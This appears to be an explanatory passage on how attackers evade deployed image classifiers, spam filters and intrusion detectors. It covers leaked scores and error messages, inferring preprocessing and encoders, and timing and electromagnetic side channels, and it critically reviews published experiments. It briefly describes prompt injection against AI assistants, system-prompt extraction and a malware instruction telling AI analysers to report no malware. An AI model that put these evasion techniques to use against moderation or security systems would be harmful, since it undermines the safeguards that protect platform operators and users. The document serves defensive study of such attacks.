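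Some services respond to an invalid request with a list of valid class names. An attacker needs to know the classes to plan a targeted attack. If the list matches the classes of a public dataset, the attacker can also train a surrogate on that dataset.

Knowing a threshold alone helps an attacker little, because they can find the boundary with a few extra queries anyway. It helps more if they have an exact copy of the model, since they can then prepare an image offline and leave a safe margin.

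When a program fails, it may print a stack trace, which lists the functions involved, often with file names and library versions. Image libraries resize pictures in slightly different ways, so an attacker who knows the library and version can reproduce the preprocessor more exactly. A file name may identify a public model. A version number may also reveal that the library has a known security hole, and an attacker who can use it to break into the server doesn't need to fool the model.

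Finally, an error message may show which component rejected the input. Like the padding error in Vaudenay's attack, this lets the attacker work on one obstacle at a time. Suppose an upload has to pass three independent checks, and a random variation has a one-in-ten chance of passing each. If all failures look alike, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average to pass all three. If the message identifies the check that failed, and the attacker can keep the parts that already work, the average drops to about 30.

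### One rejection in three wordings

Suppose the photo site's model gives a picture a score of 0.81 for nudity, and the threshold is 0.5. The site could word the rejection in at least three ways:

1. "Your picture could not be posted."
2. "Our automatic check found nudity in your picture."
3. "Blocked by image filter: nudity 0.81, limit 0.50, input 224 × 224."

The first message is generic and reveals only that the upload failed. The model may have rejected the file, but the file may also have been too large or the server too busy. If a label-based search treats every failure as a rejection by the model, a single wrong label can send a bisection in the wrong direction. To check for other causes, the attacker can upload a harmless picture of the same size and format. If the site accepts it, size and format were probably not the problem. The attacker therefore needs some extra queries because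 of the generic message, but can still learn the label.

The second message removes the ambiguity. It also names the category, so an attacker whose picture might break several rules knows which score to lower. If the site checks seven categories and names one in each rejection, there are eight possible replies, including acceptance, and each reply can carry up to three bits instead of one. But the explanation also helps honest users choose another picture or appeal the decision.

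From the first upload, the third message gives the attacker a score to improve. The site rounds the score to two decimal places, which hides many changes smaller than 0.01, so the attacker has to take larger steps or combine several readings. The message also reveals the input size. The site could keep all of this in an internal log, where developers would find it useful, and show users one of the shorter messages.

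### Systems that never reply

Both 2019 attacks depended on the researchers seeing the scores. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, first posted in 2023 and since revised, argue that outsiders often see nothing at all. A network intrusion detection system watches traffic and alerts the administrators when something looks like an attack. The sender of the malicious traffic receives neither a score nor a label, which rules out both kinds of query-based search. An intruder who had taken over enough of the system to read its alerts could use simple trial and error, which they argue would no longer be a machine learning problem.

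The attacker also doesn't know which features the system calculates from the traffic. Many published "black-box" attacks assume this knowledge, and most attacks in this field alter the features directly, although a real attacker can only alter the traffic. Some features measure the victim's replies, which the attacker doesn't control. Others depend on each other, so changing one also changes the rest, and a packet with a wrong length or flag may stop working.

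elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed attacks published since 2022 and found three approaches that came close to being practical. One adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets without any feedback, which can backfire and make the traffic easier to detect. Another trains a surrogate on traffic from infected machines, but its tests assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data. Ennaji and colleagues (2025) used side channels and inferred the detector's behaviour from response times, processor and memory use, and dropped packets. elShehaby and Matrawy object that these readings vary with network load and hardware, and that the attacker has to stay connected for so long that someone may notice.

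The argument is convincing for a system that sends nothing back and that the attacker can't obtain elsewhere. But the Proofpoint case shows how hard it is to be sure that a system gives no feedback. A spam filter isn't supposed to reveal its scores to senders either, and this one gave feedback only because a second product returned the filter's notes. An operator can't rule out such a leak by studying the detector alone.

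The Cylance case shows why the second condition matters. Skylight Cyber needed no feedback from a victim because it could test files on its own copy. elShehaby and Matrawy consider off-the-shelf detectors, but argue that differences in deployment settings make it hard to know the target accurately. That is reasonable for a detector trained on one company's traffic, but Cylance shipped its model with the product, and the same method worked on most of the malicious files the researchers tried. Features were also less of an obstacle in the Proofpoint case, because it is easy to guess that a spam filter looks at words.

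An experiment in the same paper gives some support to Proofpoint's point about frequent updates. elShehaby and Matrawy built three intrusion detectors from a public dataset and retrained them daily. They gave the attacker full access to the model and its features. Adversarial examples calculated from the current day's model greatly reduced the accuracy of all three detectors. When the attacker had to use the previous day's gradients against the retrained model, accuracy was back above 90 per cent.

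But the experiment covered only three days of one dataset, and its attacks relied on precise gradients, which go out of date quickly. A coarse bias, such as Cylance's favorable scoring of files that contain strings from one game, might survive many rounds of retraining. An attacker who kept receiving scores in bounce messages could also keep updating the surrogate.

Few controlled experiments seem to have measured how much written traces help attackers. The published accounts of the 2019 cases don't compare the attacks with versions that lacked the scores. A fair test of the Proofpoint attack would have trained one surrogate on the scores and another on the labels of the same messages, then compared how many malicious emails each helped to deliver. Of the three approaches that elShehaby and Matrawy singled out, only the one by Ennaji and colleagues used a side channel, and it didn't involve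 written text.

Recent disclosures don't add much either. The July 2026 edition of MITRE's catalogue includes 13 case studies, numbered 42 to 54, mostly about events in 2025 and early 2026. None of their summaries mentions an attack that used leaked scores or error messages. They mainly involve malicious instructions hidden in material that AI assistants read, tampered add-ons, and malware that uses language models. MITRE selects its cases, and companies have little reason to publicise a careless error message, so this is only weak evidence that such leaks have become uncommon.

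In the most similar case, from January 2026, a researcher found hundreds of openly accessible control panels for a personal AI assistant called ClawdBot. Through them he could read the assistant's configuration, and by questioning the assistant he obtained its system prompt, the hidden instructions for how it should behave. MITRE notes elsewhere in the catalogue that such information can help an attacker write malicious prompts. But the configuration also contained passwords and access keys for other services, which were more useful to an attacker than any help in fooling the model.

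Another case in the catalogue shows what an attempt without feedback might look like. In June 2025, Check Point Research reported a malware prototype that contained a written instruction for AI analysis tools to report no malware. The instruction didn't work on the models Check Point tested. MITRE doesn't say in its summary whether the unknown author had first tried it on any detector.

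## What can an attacker infer from the pattern of a system's answers?

Even if a service's error messages leak nothing, its answers still depend on how it works inside. An attacker who compares many answers can learn things that no single answer reveals, as with the photo site's cropped border.

Researchers have used comparisons of this kind to work out how a service resizes images, what type of neural network it runs and which public model its operator started from. Knowing how the service resizes images can make a later attack much more effective. There is less evidence that knowing the type of network or the public model helps an attacker fool the service.

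### What an unknown preprocessor costs the attacker

HopSkipJump sends the service altered copies of a picture, and a preprocessor can make some of those copies useless to the attacker. Suppose the service rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels. Two copies that round to the same picture must get the same label, so the attacker learns nothing from the second query.

Resizing discards information too. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour, keeps one pixel from each block, or about one in 21 when it shrinks a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224. HopSkipJump alters all the pixels at random, so about 95 per cent of its alterations never reach the model. The attack has no way to identify these, so they remain in the final picture.

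If the perturbation is spread evenly, its length should grow in proportion to the width of the picture, here by a factor of 1,024/224, or about 4.6. Sitawarin and colleagues found almost exactly this increase when they ran HopSkipJump against a ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The average L2 distance was 3.6 without a preprocessor and 16.5 with this one. For pictures 512 pixels wide, the expected distance is 8.2, and they measured 8.1.

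Many services use smoother resizing methods. Bilinear resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted average of four old ones, and bicubic resizing uses sixteen. With bilinear resizing, the average distance rose to 25.5, but an attack that took the resizing into account reduced it to 6.0. The table gives the results for HopSkipJump with 5,000 queries per picture, averaged over 1,000 pictures. The resized pictures were 1,024 pixels wide.

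| Step before the model | Distance if the attacker ignores it | Distance if the attacker allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear resizing | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Bicubic resizing | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

More queries don't make up for not knowing that a system resizes its input. Sitawarin and colleagues tested a targeted attack called QEBA against nearest-neighbour resizing, allowing between 500 and 50,000 queries per picture. The distance between the original and altered pictures stopped falling after about 10,000 queries. At every query budget, it was 4.5 to 4.8 times as large for an attacker who ignored the resizing as for one who accounted for it.

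### Searching behind a known preprocessor

An attacker who knows how a service crops or resizes pictures can avoid wasting queries by shrinking their own copy the same way and running an ordinary attack on the small version. The service then has nothing left to shrink, so the model receives each query as the attacker sent it.

The attack produces a small adversarial picture, but the attacker wants a large one that shrinks to it. Many large pictures do, and the best is the one closest to the original. Suppose the resize averages two pixels, p₁ and p₂, into one, and the attack found that the averaged pixel has to rise by 0.1. Raising p₁ alone by 0.2 would achieve this with a perturbation of length 0.2. Raising both pixels by 0.1 has the same effect, with a length of only √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14.

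No other choice is shorter. Any other pair of changes with the right average has the form 0.1 + c and 0.1 − c, and its squared length is 0.02 + 2c², which is smallest when c is zero. For a whole picture, Sitawarin and colleagues write the same solution as

x′ = x + M⁺(z′ − z)

where x is the original large picture, z is its shrunken version, z′ is the small adversarial picture and x′ is the large one that the attacker wants. M is the table of weights that the resize uses, so that z = Mx. M⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which turns a desired change in the small picture into the shortest change in the large picture that produces it. In the example, M is the row (½, ½) and M⁺ is the column (1, 1), so a desired rise of 0.1 becomes a rise of 0.1 in both pixels. The formula ignores the fact that pixel values have an upper limit and come in whole steps, so the attacker may have to adjust the result slightly.

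The formula also explains why an attacker who knows the resize can bring the distance back to 3.7 for nearest-neighbour but only to 6.0 for bilinear. If the resize keeps p₁ and drops p₂, the attacker raises p₁ by 0.1, and the perturbation is the same length as in the small picture. Averaging spreads the change over more pixels and lengthens the perturbation by a factor of √2 in the example, or 2 if four pixels have equal weight. Bilinear weights are usually unequal, which brings the factor below 2, and the measured factor was about 1.7.

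Detailed results from Sitawarin and colleagues include exceptions to their claim that this method always beats an attack that ignores the resizing. When bilinear resizing reduced pictures only from 256 to 224 pixels, HopSkipJump reached an average distance of 6.1 with the method and 5.1 without it. With the method, the attack looks for the shortest change in the small picture, which needn't lead to the shortest change in the large one. Such a slight reduction also leaves little waste to avoid.

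Rounding and JPEG compression need another method, because the pictures they produce can't differ by arbitrarily small amounts. The attacker runs each randomly altered picture through a copy of the preprocessor, sends the result to the system, and attributes the returned label to whatever part of the alteration survived. This steers the search towards changes that will reach the model.

With each step, the informed attacker found a smaller perturbation (3.1 and 1.5) than on the bare model (3.6), likely because rounding can enlarge a small change. If a pixel value lies just below the point where it rounds up, a tiny increase moves the processed value by a whole level.

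The distances in the table come from the best of several attack settings. With HopSkipJump's default settings, the distance under JPEG compression was 22.2 for the informed attacker and 29.2 for the uninformed one. An attacker would need additional queries, not counted in the 5,000 per picture, to find good settings.

Knowing the preprocessing steps also helped less when a system applied several in sequence, as many real services do. In one test, the system resized each picture, cropped it and compressed it as a JPEG. The targeted QEBA attack reached an average distance of 283.1 without knowledge of these steps and 153.7 with it. The distance was 19.1 on the model without preprocessing, so even an attacker who knew the steps was far from undoing their combined effect.

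### How the attacker identifies the preprocessor

So far the attacker has known the preprocessor. To infer it from labels alone, Sitawarin and colleagues start with two pictures that get different labels from the model but differ only in one value of one pixel, by the smallest possible step. The attacker can produce such a pair from any two pictures with different labels by repeatedly halving the difference between them, which takes about 40 queries.

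Both pictures lie practically on the decision boundary, so their labels are very sensitive to any change that reaches the model. The attacker guesses a preprocessor and alters both pictures in a way that this preprocessor would erase. For example, to test whether the service crops to the central 224 × 224 pixels, the attacker changes only pixels outside that square. If the guess is correct, the model receives the same inputs as before and both labels stay the same. If the guess is wrong, the alteration probably reaches the model and pushes both pictures to the same side of the boundary, which changes one of the labels.

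Sometimes both labels stay the same by luck even though the guess is wrong, so the attacker repeats the test with new alterations until the chance of accepting a wrong guess is below 1 per cent.

Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public library of models. They could check their answers because most of the models came with a description of their preprocessing. For each experiment they sampled ten models at random.

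| What the attacker had to find | Average queries |
|---|---|
| Resizing, from a short list of typical settings | 49 |
| Resizing, to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |
| Cropping, by any amount | 52 |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 to 100 | 70 |

An attacker can find the crop size in few queries by using bisection. If the service crops to 224 pixels and the attacker guesses 240, altering the pixels outside the guessed square doesn't change the labels, because the service discards those pixels too. If the labels stay the same, the attacker tries a smaller square, and if a label changes, a larger one. Bisection doesn't work for resizing, so the attacker has to try the possible sizes and methods one by one. The number of queries then depends on luck, and its standard deviation was 543. The short list had only 14 combinations, from seven common sizes and two methods.

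Even 632 queries are few compared with the 5,000 that the attack uses on each picture, and the attacker needs them only once per service. On the photo site, the number of rejections may matter more than the total number of queries. When a guess is correct, the site accepts one picture of the pair and rejects the other, so roughly half of these uploads would fail. An attacker who needs 50 queries would get about 25 rejections, enough to lose an account that the site suspends after 20.

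The method can only find a preprocessor that is on the attacker's list. If an operator uses an unusual resizing routine or a custom filter, the attacker may find no match. A service with several preprocessing steps is less of a problem, because the attacker can identify them one at a time and treat the remaining steps as part of the model. But each step still has to be on the list, and a step that behaves randomly would change the labels even when the attacker's guess was right.

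Sitawarin and colleagues inferred the preprocessing of hosted models, but they measured the reduction in perturbation size on their own ResNet-18, whose preprocessing they already knew. Their results make it likely that an attacker could infer a hosted service's preprocessing and use it to find smaller perturbations against that service, but they don't show how much smaller.

### Pictures that change when they shrink

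A resize that ignores most pixels also allows the image-scaling attack, which Xiao and colleagues described in 2019. The attacker changes only the pixels that the resize reads, so that the shrunken picture shows something different from the full one. Someone looking at the full picture hardly notices the changed pixels among the rest. For example, a person may see a cat in the full picture, while the classifier receives a small picture of a dog and correctly labels it as a dog.

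The trick also gives the attacker another way to test a guess about the preprocessor. The attacker builds a picture that turns into a dog when resized to one particular size by one particular method, then checks whether the service answers "dog". Trying all the standard combinations takes hundreds of queries, but Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) point out in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* that the attacker can reuse the result, because an operator rarely changes the resizing of a model already in service.

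They also used the weakness to hide an ordinary adversarial perturbation instead of a whole second picture. Their version of HopSkipJump chooses random alterations at the model's input size, then computes which pixels of the large picture would produce them. On a ResNet-50 with pictures 672 pixels wide, the median distance after 10,000 queries was 0.45, compared with 1.42 without this step.

Gao and colleagues divide their distances by the factor by which the picture shrinks, here 3, so their figures aren't comparable with those of Sitawarin and colleagues. The division also affects comparisons between pictures of different sizes. In a test on a face classifier, the median distance was 5.26 when the attacker uploaded pictures at the model's own width of 224 pixels, 1.73 at three times that width and 1.03 at five times. Undoing the division gives 5.3, 5.2 and 5.2, so the total change stayed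 about the same. The larger pictures just had more untouched pixels around the altered ones, which may well make the change harder to see but doesn't mean that the attacker found a weaker spot in the model.

The same caution applies to their test on a live service, Tencent Cloud's image analysis. They sent 3,000 queries per picture, at a cost of $1.18, and counted an attack as successful if the adjusted distance was at most 2. The attack that exploited the resizing succeeded on 51.7 per cent of pictures, compared with 21.8 per cent for an ordinary attack on small pictures. They set out to test 100 pictures, but the percentages fit samples of 58 and 55, perhaps because the service had mislabelled the others from the start. The gap is still large enough to be convincing, but the test is from 2022 and doesn't show how the service handles large pictures today.

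Knowing about a filter applied before the resize can matter even more than knowing about the resize. A median filter replaces each pixel that the resize would read with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated changes. Against a system with this filter, the attack of Gao and colleagues reached a median distance of 1.24 after 10,000 queries if it allowed for the filter and 6.01 if it didn't. An ordinary attack on small pictures reached 1.78, so an attacker who knew about the resize but not the filter would have done better to ignore both.

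Some preprocessors give the attacker little to exploit even when the attacker knows them. The attack depends on a resize that weights some pixels much more than others. If the resize averages all the pixels in each block equally, the attacker has to change the whole block to change the result. Gao and colleagues couldn't gain any advantage over a filter that picks pixels at random from the neighbourhood, because on average it also weights them equally.

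### The network's architecture and training

The answers also contain information about the model behind the preprocessor. Two equally accurate classifiers can give different scores to the same picture, partly because their developers built and trained them differently.

*Whitening Black-Box Neural Networks*, a 2017 preprint by Oh, Augustin and colleagues, describes a network trained to recognise these differences. The researchers trained 10,000 classifiers of handwritten digits that varied in 12 attributes, such as the number of layers, the training method and the part of the data used for training. They removed the less accurate ones and combined some of the others into groups that vote. They then sent the same 100 pictures to 5,000 of the resulting classifiers and trained the network to predict the 12 attributes from the answers. They tested it on 1,000 classifiers it had not encountered.

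When the classifiers returned all their scores, the predictions were right 73.4 per cent of the time, averaged over the attributes, compared with 34.9 per cent for random guessing. When the classifiers returned only a label for each picture, the figure was 54.4 per cent, so hiding the scores removed about half of the advantage over guessing. Perhaps most surprisingly, the answers also revealed a lot about the training data. The developers had trained each classifier on the full set, one of two halves or one of four quarters. The second network picked the right one of the seven in 90 per cent of cases with scores and 51.4 per cent with labels.

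An attacker can infer some attributes of a classifier from a single label. Oh and colleagues constructed a picture that classifiers tend to label "1" if they use max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small area, and "0" if they don't. The label correctly showed whether a classifier used max-pooling for 94.8 per cent of the classifiers. But the picture doesn't look like a digit, so a service that checks its inputs might detect it.

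The attacker doesn't need an exact copy of the hidden model among the training examples. In one experiment, the second network learned only from classifiers with few layers and was then tested on deeper ones. It kept about 81 per cent of its advantage over guessing.

Oh and colleagues could make many digit classifiers because they are small and quick to train. For photographs, they used 19 public classifiers from five families, such as ResNet and VGG, and predicted only the family. With 100 queries, they were right 90.4 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. The hidden model always belonged to one of the five families, and they had trained the second network on other members of the same family.

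They then tested whether the prediction helped an attack by making adversarial examples on public surrogate models and sending them to the hidden model. The hidden model misclassified 82.2 per cent of the pictures when the surrogates came from several families, and 85.7 per cent when they came from the predicted family. Perfect knowledge of the family would have given 86.2 per cent, so the prediction was nearly as useful as knowing the family, but even knowing it would have added only four percentage points on average.

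The results differed widely between families. Choosing surrogates from the right family instead of a mixed group raised the misclassification rate from 75 to 87 per cent for ResNets and from 80 to 90 per cent for DenseNets. For the two VGG families, the mixed group did almost as well as surrogates from the right family. For SqueezeNets, the mixed group did better, with 70 per cent against 64. These rates come from 100 pictures, about 30 per cent of which the models misclassified without any attack. An attacker with a good mixed group of surrogates may therefore have little reason to identify the family first, even though doing so takes only 100 queries.

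Oh and colleagues tested only surrogate attacks that never query the target during the search. The best attacks in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues combine the target's replies with surrogate gradients. Such attacks might benefit more from a surrogate of the right family, or they might benefit less, since the replies can correct for a poor surrogate.

### The public encoder behind a service

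Many companies build an image model by adding a small classifier to a public encoder, a large network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. They train only the classifier. The embedding summarises the content of the picture, so similar pictures usually get similar embeddings. An attacker who learns which encoder a company used can download most of its model.

Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, identify the encoder with pictures that only one encoder confuses:

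1. The attacker chooses an ordinary photograph and a candidate encoder.
2. Starting from random noise, the attacker adjusts a second picture until the candidate gives it almost the same embedding as the photograph. To a person, and to other encoders, the two still look different.
3. The attacker sends both pictures to the service. If the service uses the candidate, its small classifier receives nearly identical embeddings and will probably give both pictures the same label.

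Fu and colleagues scored each candidate encoder out of 50, using ten photographs and five matching noise pictures for each photograph. They built 18 image classification services from six public encoders and three datasets. The attack identified the right encoder for 16 of the services and returned no result for the other two.

The attacker sends only about 300 pictures to the service itself and needs only the labels it returns. Most of the work goes into making the noise pictures. If the attacker can reach a candidate encoder only through a paid interface, this step takes a million queries to that encoder, which Fu and colleagues estimate would cost no more than $100. An attacker who has downloaded the encoder can do this step offline and calculate the gradients directly.

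The rule for choosing a winner is less reliable than the success rate suggests. The rule subtracts the average score of all the candidates from each candidate's score and divides by their standard deviation. If exactly one candidate's result is above 1.7, that candidate wins. With six candidates, the largest possible result is 2.04, and a candidate reaches it whenever it has any matches and the others have none. One encoder reached it with a single match out of 50 on a service that classified food into 101 types, while another reached it with 18 matches on a different service. A single match could easily be luck, so a more careful attacker would make more noise pictures before relying on it.

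Fu and colleagues say that their attack never selects a wrong encoder, even if the right one isn't among the candidates. But in their own test of that case, it selected a wrong one for one of six services. As with preprocessors, the result depends on the list of candidates, and here a list that lacks the right encoder can mislead the attacker instead of just producing no answer.

They also tested the method on LLaVA, a public model that answers questions about pictures. LLaVA returns text instead of a label, so they asked it to rate how similar the noise pictures were to the photographs. The correct encoder had the highest average rating of the seven candidates, 0.73 against 0.66 for the next, and was the only one above the threshold.

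Knowing which encoder a service used helped with copying it. Fu and colleagues had three services label 50,000 unrelated photographs and trained copies on the labels. For a service that recognises ten kinds of everyday objects and animals, a copy built on the same encoder as the service was 89.4 per cent accurate. A copy built on a different encoder reached 72.9 per cent, and one trained without any encoder reached 15.8 per cent. For the food service, the figures were 49.1, 24.0 and 3.6 per cent. The comparison with a different encoder is more informative, since any attacker can download some encoder. But Fu and colleagues tried only one wrong encoder, and a better alternative might have narrowed the gap.

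A more accurate copy should also be a better surrogate for making adversarial examples, but they didn't test this on the copied services. They did use LLaVA's encoder to make two pictures that look like harmless mosaics and cause the model to report false medical information. These examples show that the attack can work with the right encoder, but not how often it works or whether a similar encoder would have done as well. LLaVA's developers had also published the encoder's name, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to infer it. It is therefore plausible that inferring the encoder helps an attacker fool a service, but the benefit hasn't been measured.

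### Steps that the queries never pass through

An attacker can infer only the processing steps that occur between the query and the reply, but a picture may go through other steps later. For example, an attacker might perfect a picture against a commercial recognition service that returns scores, then post it on a site that compresses every upload before checking it. The recognition service's answers would give the attacker no information about that compression.

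Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, measured how much JPEG compression weakens adversarial images. They ran four score-based attacks on their own ResNet152V2, using 150 pictures of cats per attack, to try to make it classify them as "dog". They then saved the results as JPEG files and counted a picture as surviving if its "dog" score fell by less than 0.05.

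Few pictures survived compression. The share was 2.0 and 1.3 per cent for two versions of an attack called SimBA, 15.3 per cent for Square Attack, which adds large coloured squares, and 18.7 per cent for ECLIPSE, which Panebianco and colleagues designed to withstand compression. In their conclusion they report a success rate of 89 per cent for ECLIPSE, but that is the share of pictures whose score fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" passes 0.5, so if a picture loses 0.25, the model may well label it "cat" again. The share that still fooled the model probably lies between 18.7 and 89 per cent.

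ECLIPSE's advantage comes from blurring its estimate of the gradient. Neighbouring pixels then change together, whereas JPEG compression mostly removes fine detail. Without the blurring, only 0.7 per cent of the pictures survived compression. An attacker can thus prepare for compression in general without knowing the exact settings, though the changes to the picture may be more visible. In a survey of 127 people, more than half thought Square Attack's pictures were very visibly altered. ECLIPSE's changes were less noticeable, with 63 per cent of ratings at "not altered" or "slightly visible".

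Panebianco and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew the compression settings and included them in the search. Results from Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that such an attacker would do much better. On a site that shows uploads publicly, the settings may be easy to find, because a JPEG file contains the tables the compressor used. The attacker can post a harmless picture, download it and read the tables.

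## What do response times and physical signals reveal?

Anyone who sends a query can measure how long the reply takes. This time usually reveals little about a picture, because most image classifiers do the same arithmetic for every picture of a given size. It reveals more when a system includes a step that takes longer for some pictures than for others. Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, studied such a step in an object detector, a program that finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each one. By timing the detector, they could hide objects from it with smaller changes to the picture than the same method needed without timings.

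### Why a confident detector takes longer

The detector was YOLOv3, a public model. Its neural network proposes a large number of boxes and gives each a score for how likely it is to contain an object. The detector drops the boxes with low scores. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so a final step, non-maximum suppression (NMS), keeps the best box and removes its duplicates:

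1. Take the box with the highest score and put it in the output.
2. Compare it with each remaining box, by dividing the area that the two boxes share by the total area that they cover.
3. Delete every box for which this ratio reaches a set threshold, because it probably surrounds the same object.
4. Repeat until no boxes are left.

Suppose a picture shows one person, and 40 boxes around that person survive the first filter. NMS makes 39 comparisons and stops. If the picture shows five people standing apart, with 40 boxes around each, NMS makes 199 comparisons in the first round, 159 in the second and 595 in all. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the number of boxes times the number of objects.

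The number of boxes depends in turn on the network's confidence. When the network recognises a person easily, many overlapping boxes score high enough to pass the first filter. If an attacker alters the picture to lower the scores, boxes drop out one by one. NMS then has fewer boxes to process, so the detector still reports a person but does so slightly sooner.

Biton and colleagues timed NMS on pictures of single objects, taken from 1,500 photographs in the public COCO collection. The rank correlation between the number of boxes and the running time was 0.83, where 1 would mean that a picture with more boxes always took longer.

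An attacker can enlarge the timing differences by tiling, or sending a picture of many copies of the same object. One extra box around a single person adds one NMS comparison. In a 3-by-3 grid of the same person, one extra box per copy adds 45 comparisons, because some boxes go through up to nine rounds. In a 7-by-7 grid, it adds 1,225. The correlation rose to 0.86 with the smaller grid and 0.90 with the larger one. The timing differences should grow much faster than the correlation, which helps the attacker when a network connection adds noise.

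There is less evidence for the link between response time and confidence. Biton and colleagues describe the relationship as strong, but they tested it on 12 different pictures, each tiled 140 times, whereas an attacker needs to compare slightly different versions of one picture.

An outsider can time only the whole reply, not NMS alone. The neural network's share of that time depends on the picture's size but not its content. Biton and colleagues estimated this share by sending all-black pictures of 78 sizes, in which the detector finds nothing and NMS has almost nothing to process. They fitted a straight line to these times and subtracted its prediction from the time for each real picture. An attacker who compares only pictures of equal size could skip this step, because the network's share is the same for each.

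They also sent pictures as ordinary web requests from a client to a server over a virtual private network. The correlation with the number of boxes was only slightly lower than before. Slow software probably explains much of this result. In another of their experiments, with pictures tiled 5 by 5, NMS alone took an estimated 75 seconds or more for some pictures, and almost any connection is steady enough to reveal differences that large. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, running time in practice also depends on whether the software limits the number of boxes and how well it processes them in parallel. A fast implementation would produce a much weaker signal, and a commercial service would probably abandon a request long before 75 seconds.

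### Hiding an object from the detector

The attacker in this experiment sees which objects the detector reports but not their scores. Starting from a picture of one object, the attack repeats four steps:

1. Send the current picture. If the detector no longer finds the object, stop.
2. Make 20 copies with different random noise, tile each copy, send it and record the time.
3. Weight each copy's noise by how much sooner its reply came than the reply for the current picture. If the reply came later, the weight is negative.
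4. Add up the weighted noise and move the picture a short distance in the resulting direction.

This is the score-based gradient estimate with one-sided differences, except that the response time replaces the score. Each round takes at least 21 queries.

Biton and colleagues tested the attack on 280 COCO images and compared it with a version that ignored the timings. They report that the perturbations were significantly smaller in L2 distance when the attack used the timings.

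But the version without timings was a weak baseline. It gave a copy's noise a positive weight if the noise hid the object and an equally large negative weight if it didn't. At the start, the detector usually finds the object in all 20 copies, so all the weights are equal and the attack moves away from the average of 20 random patterns. That average is itself a random direction, so the attack takes random steps until the noise happens to hide the object in some of the copies. HopSkipJump avoids this problem by staying near the decision boundary. The version with timings clearly did better than the version without them, but Biton and colleagues didn't test it against a leading label-based attack. They also compared only the size of the perturbations, not the number of queries.

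Their attack also needed a smaller perturbation when the detector found more copies of the object in a tiled picture and the timing signal was therefore stronger. This makes it more likely that the timings themselves made the difference, since an object that the detector recognises even at a tiny size should otherwise be harder to hide. The detector didn't always find every copy, probably because the experiment shrank each picture to 416 by 416 pixels. A service that shrinks every upload to a fixed size may therefore unintentionally weaken the signal, because only a limited number of recognisable copies fit into the picture.

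The attack works only on detectors that use NMS. Biton and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that some newer detectors were about as accurate without it. In 2026, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* still used NMS as its main example of a step whose running time depends on the image. This suggests NMS remains common, although it doesn't show what share of deployed detectors use it.

### Counting active units on a small chip

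On simple hardware, the neural network itself can take longer for some pictures than for others. Nakai, Suzuki and Fujino (2021), in *Timing Black-Box Attacks*, used these timing differences to attack classifiers on two microcontrollers, the small processors found in sensors and household appliances. In one of their scenarios, the attacker prepares adversarial examples on a device they own, then uses them against other devices that contain the same protected model.

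Many networks use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is active if its number is positive. On one of the chips, an ARM Cortex-M4, the code took two clock cycles longer for an active unit than for an inactive one, so the total time rose with the number of active units.

The attacker raises one pixel by a small amount ε and times the classifier, then lowers the same pixel by ε and times the classifier again. After doing this for every pixel, the attacker changes all the pixels at once, each in the direction that took longer. If the label is still correct, the attacker increases ε by 0.05, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and starts again. A picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so each pass takes 1,568 queries. For an example that needed an ε of 0.15, Nakai and colleagues report 4,704 queries, which is three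 passes.

Nakai and colleagues tested whether a longer running time should lead to a wrong answer by switching units in the first layer on or off in a simulation. The probability of the correct label fell as the number of active units moved away from its normal value in either direction, and it fell more when the number rose. Running time therefore can't stand in for the score as NMS time can. The attacker can't use it to work out how close the picture is to the decision boundary or which wrong class it is approaching, so the attack disturbs the network in general and can't aim at a particular wrong answer.

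The timing attack still worked better than random noise. On 1,000 pictures of digits, the average ε at which the classifier went wrong was 0.16 with the timings and 0.35 with noise. On 1,000 small colour photographs, which Nakai and colleagues tested on a Cortex-M7 chip, the averages were 0.26 and 0.44. They increased ε until the classifier failed, so they measured these averages instead of a success rate. Changing every pixel value by 0.26, about a quarter of the full range, would be easy to see.

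Random noise is an even weaker baseline than the one in the NMS experiment. Nakai and colleagues didn't run a label-based attack. They cite an earlier paper's figures of 23,000 to 300,000 queries for score-free attacks on digits, but those attacks may have produced much smaller perturbations, so it is hard to say whether the timings saved any queries.

The experiments are more convincing about the cause of the leak. When Nakai and colleagues rewrote ReLU so that it always took the same time, the average ε needed for ten test digits rose from 0.135 to 0.38, above the 0.27 needed with random noise. The attacker did worse than with no guidance because the remaining timing differences had nothing to do with active units.

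The leak also depends heavily on the hardware. The attack did no better than noise on a small graphics processor, the Jetson Nano, or on Google's Coral Edge TPU, a chip designed for neural networks. Nakai and colleagues think this is because both chips process many units at once. They suggest the leak could return on chips that save time by skipping inactive units.

Even on a simple chip, the signal is tiny, at two cycles of the Cortex-M4, or about 17 nanoseconds. The overhead that Nakai and colleagues report for their rewritten ReLU suggests that a whole run of the classifier takes about 0.2 seconds. They timed the board from a computer over a serial connection. Over an internet connection whose delay varies by a millisecond, an attacker would have to average billions of readings to detect that one unit had switched on.

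### Reading scores from electromagnetic emissions

A processor also gives off faint electromagnetic signals that depend on the numbers it is handling. In *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, Coqueret and Sentieys (2023) used these signals to recover the scores of a digit classifier running on a Cortex-M7 chip. They placed a probe near the chip and recorded the signals with an oscilloscope.

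They aimed at the last step of the classifier, called softmax. The network produces a raw score z for each class, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

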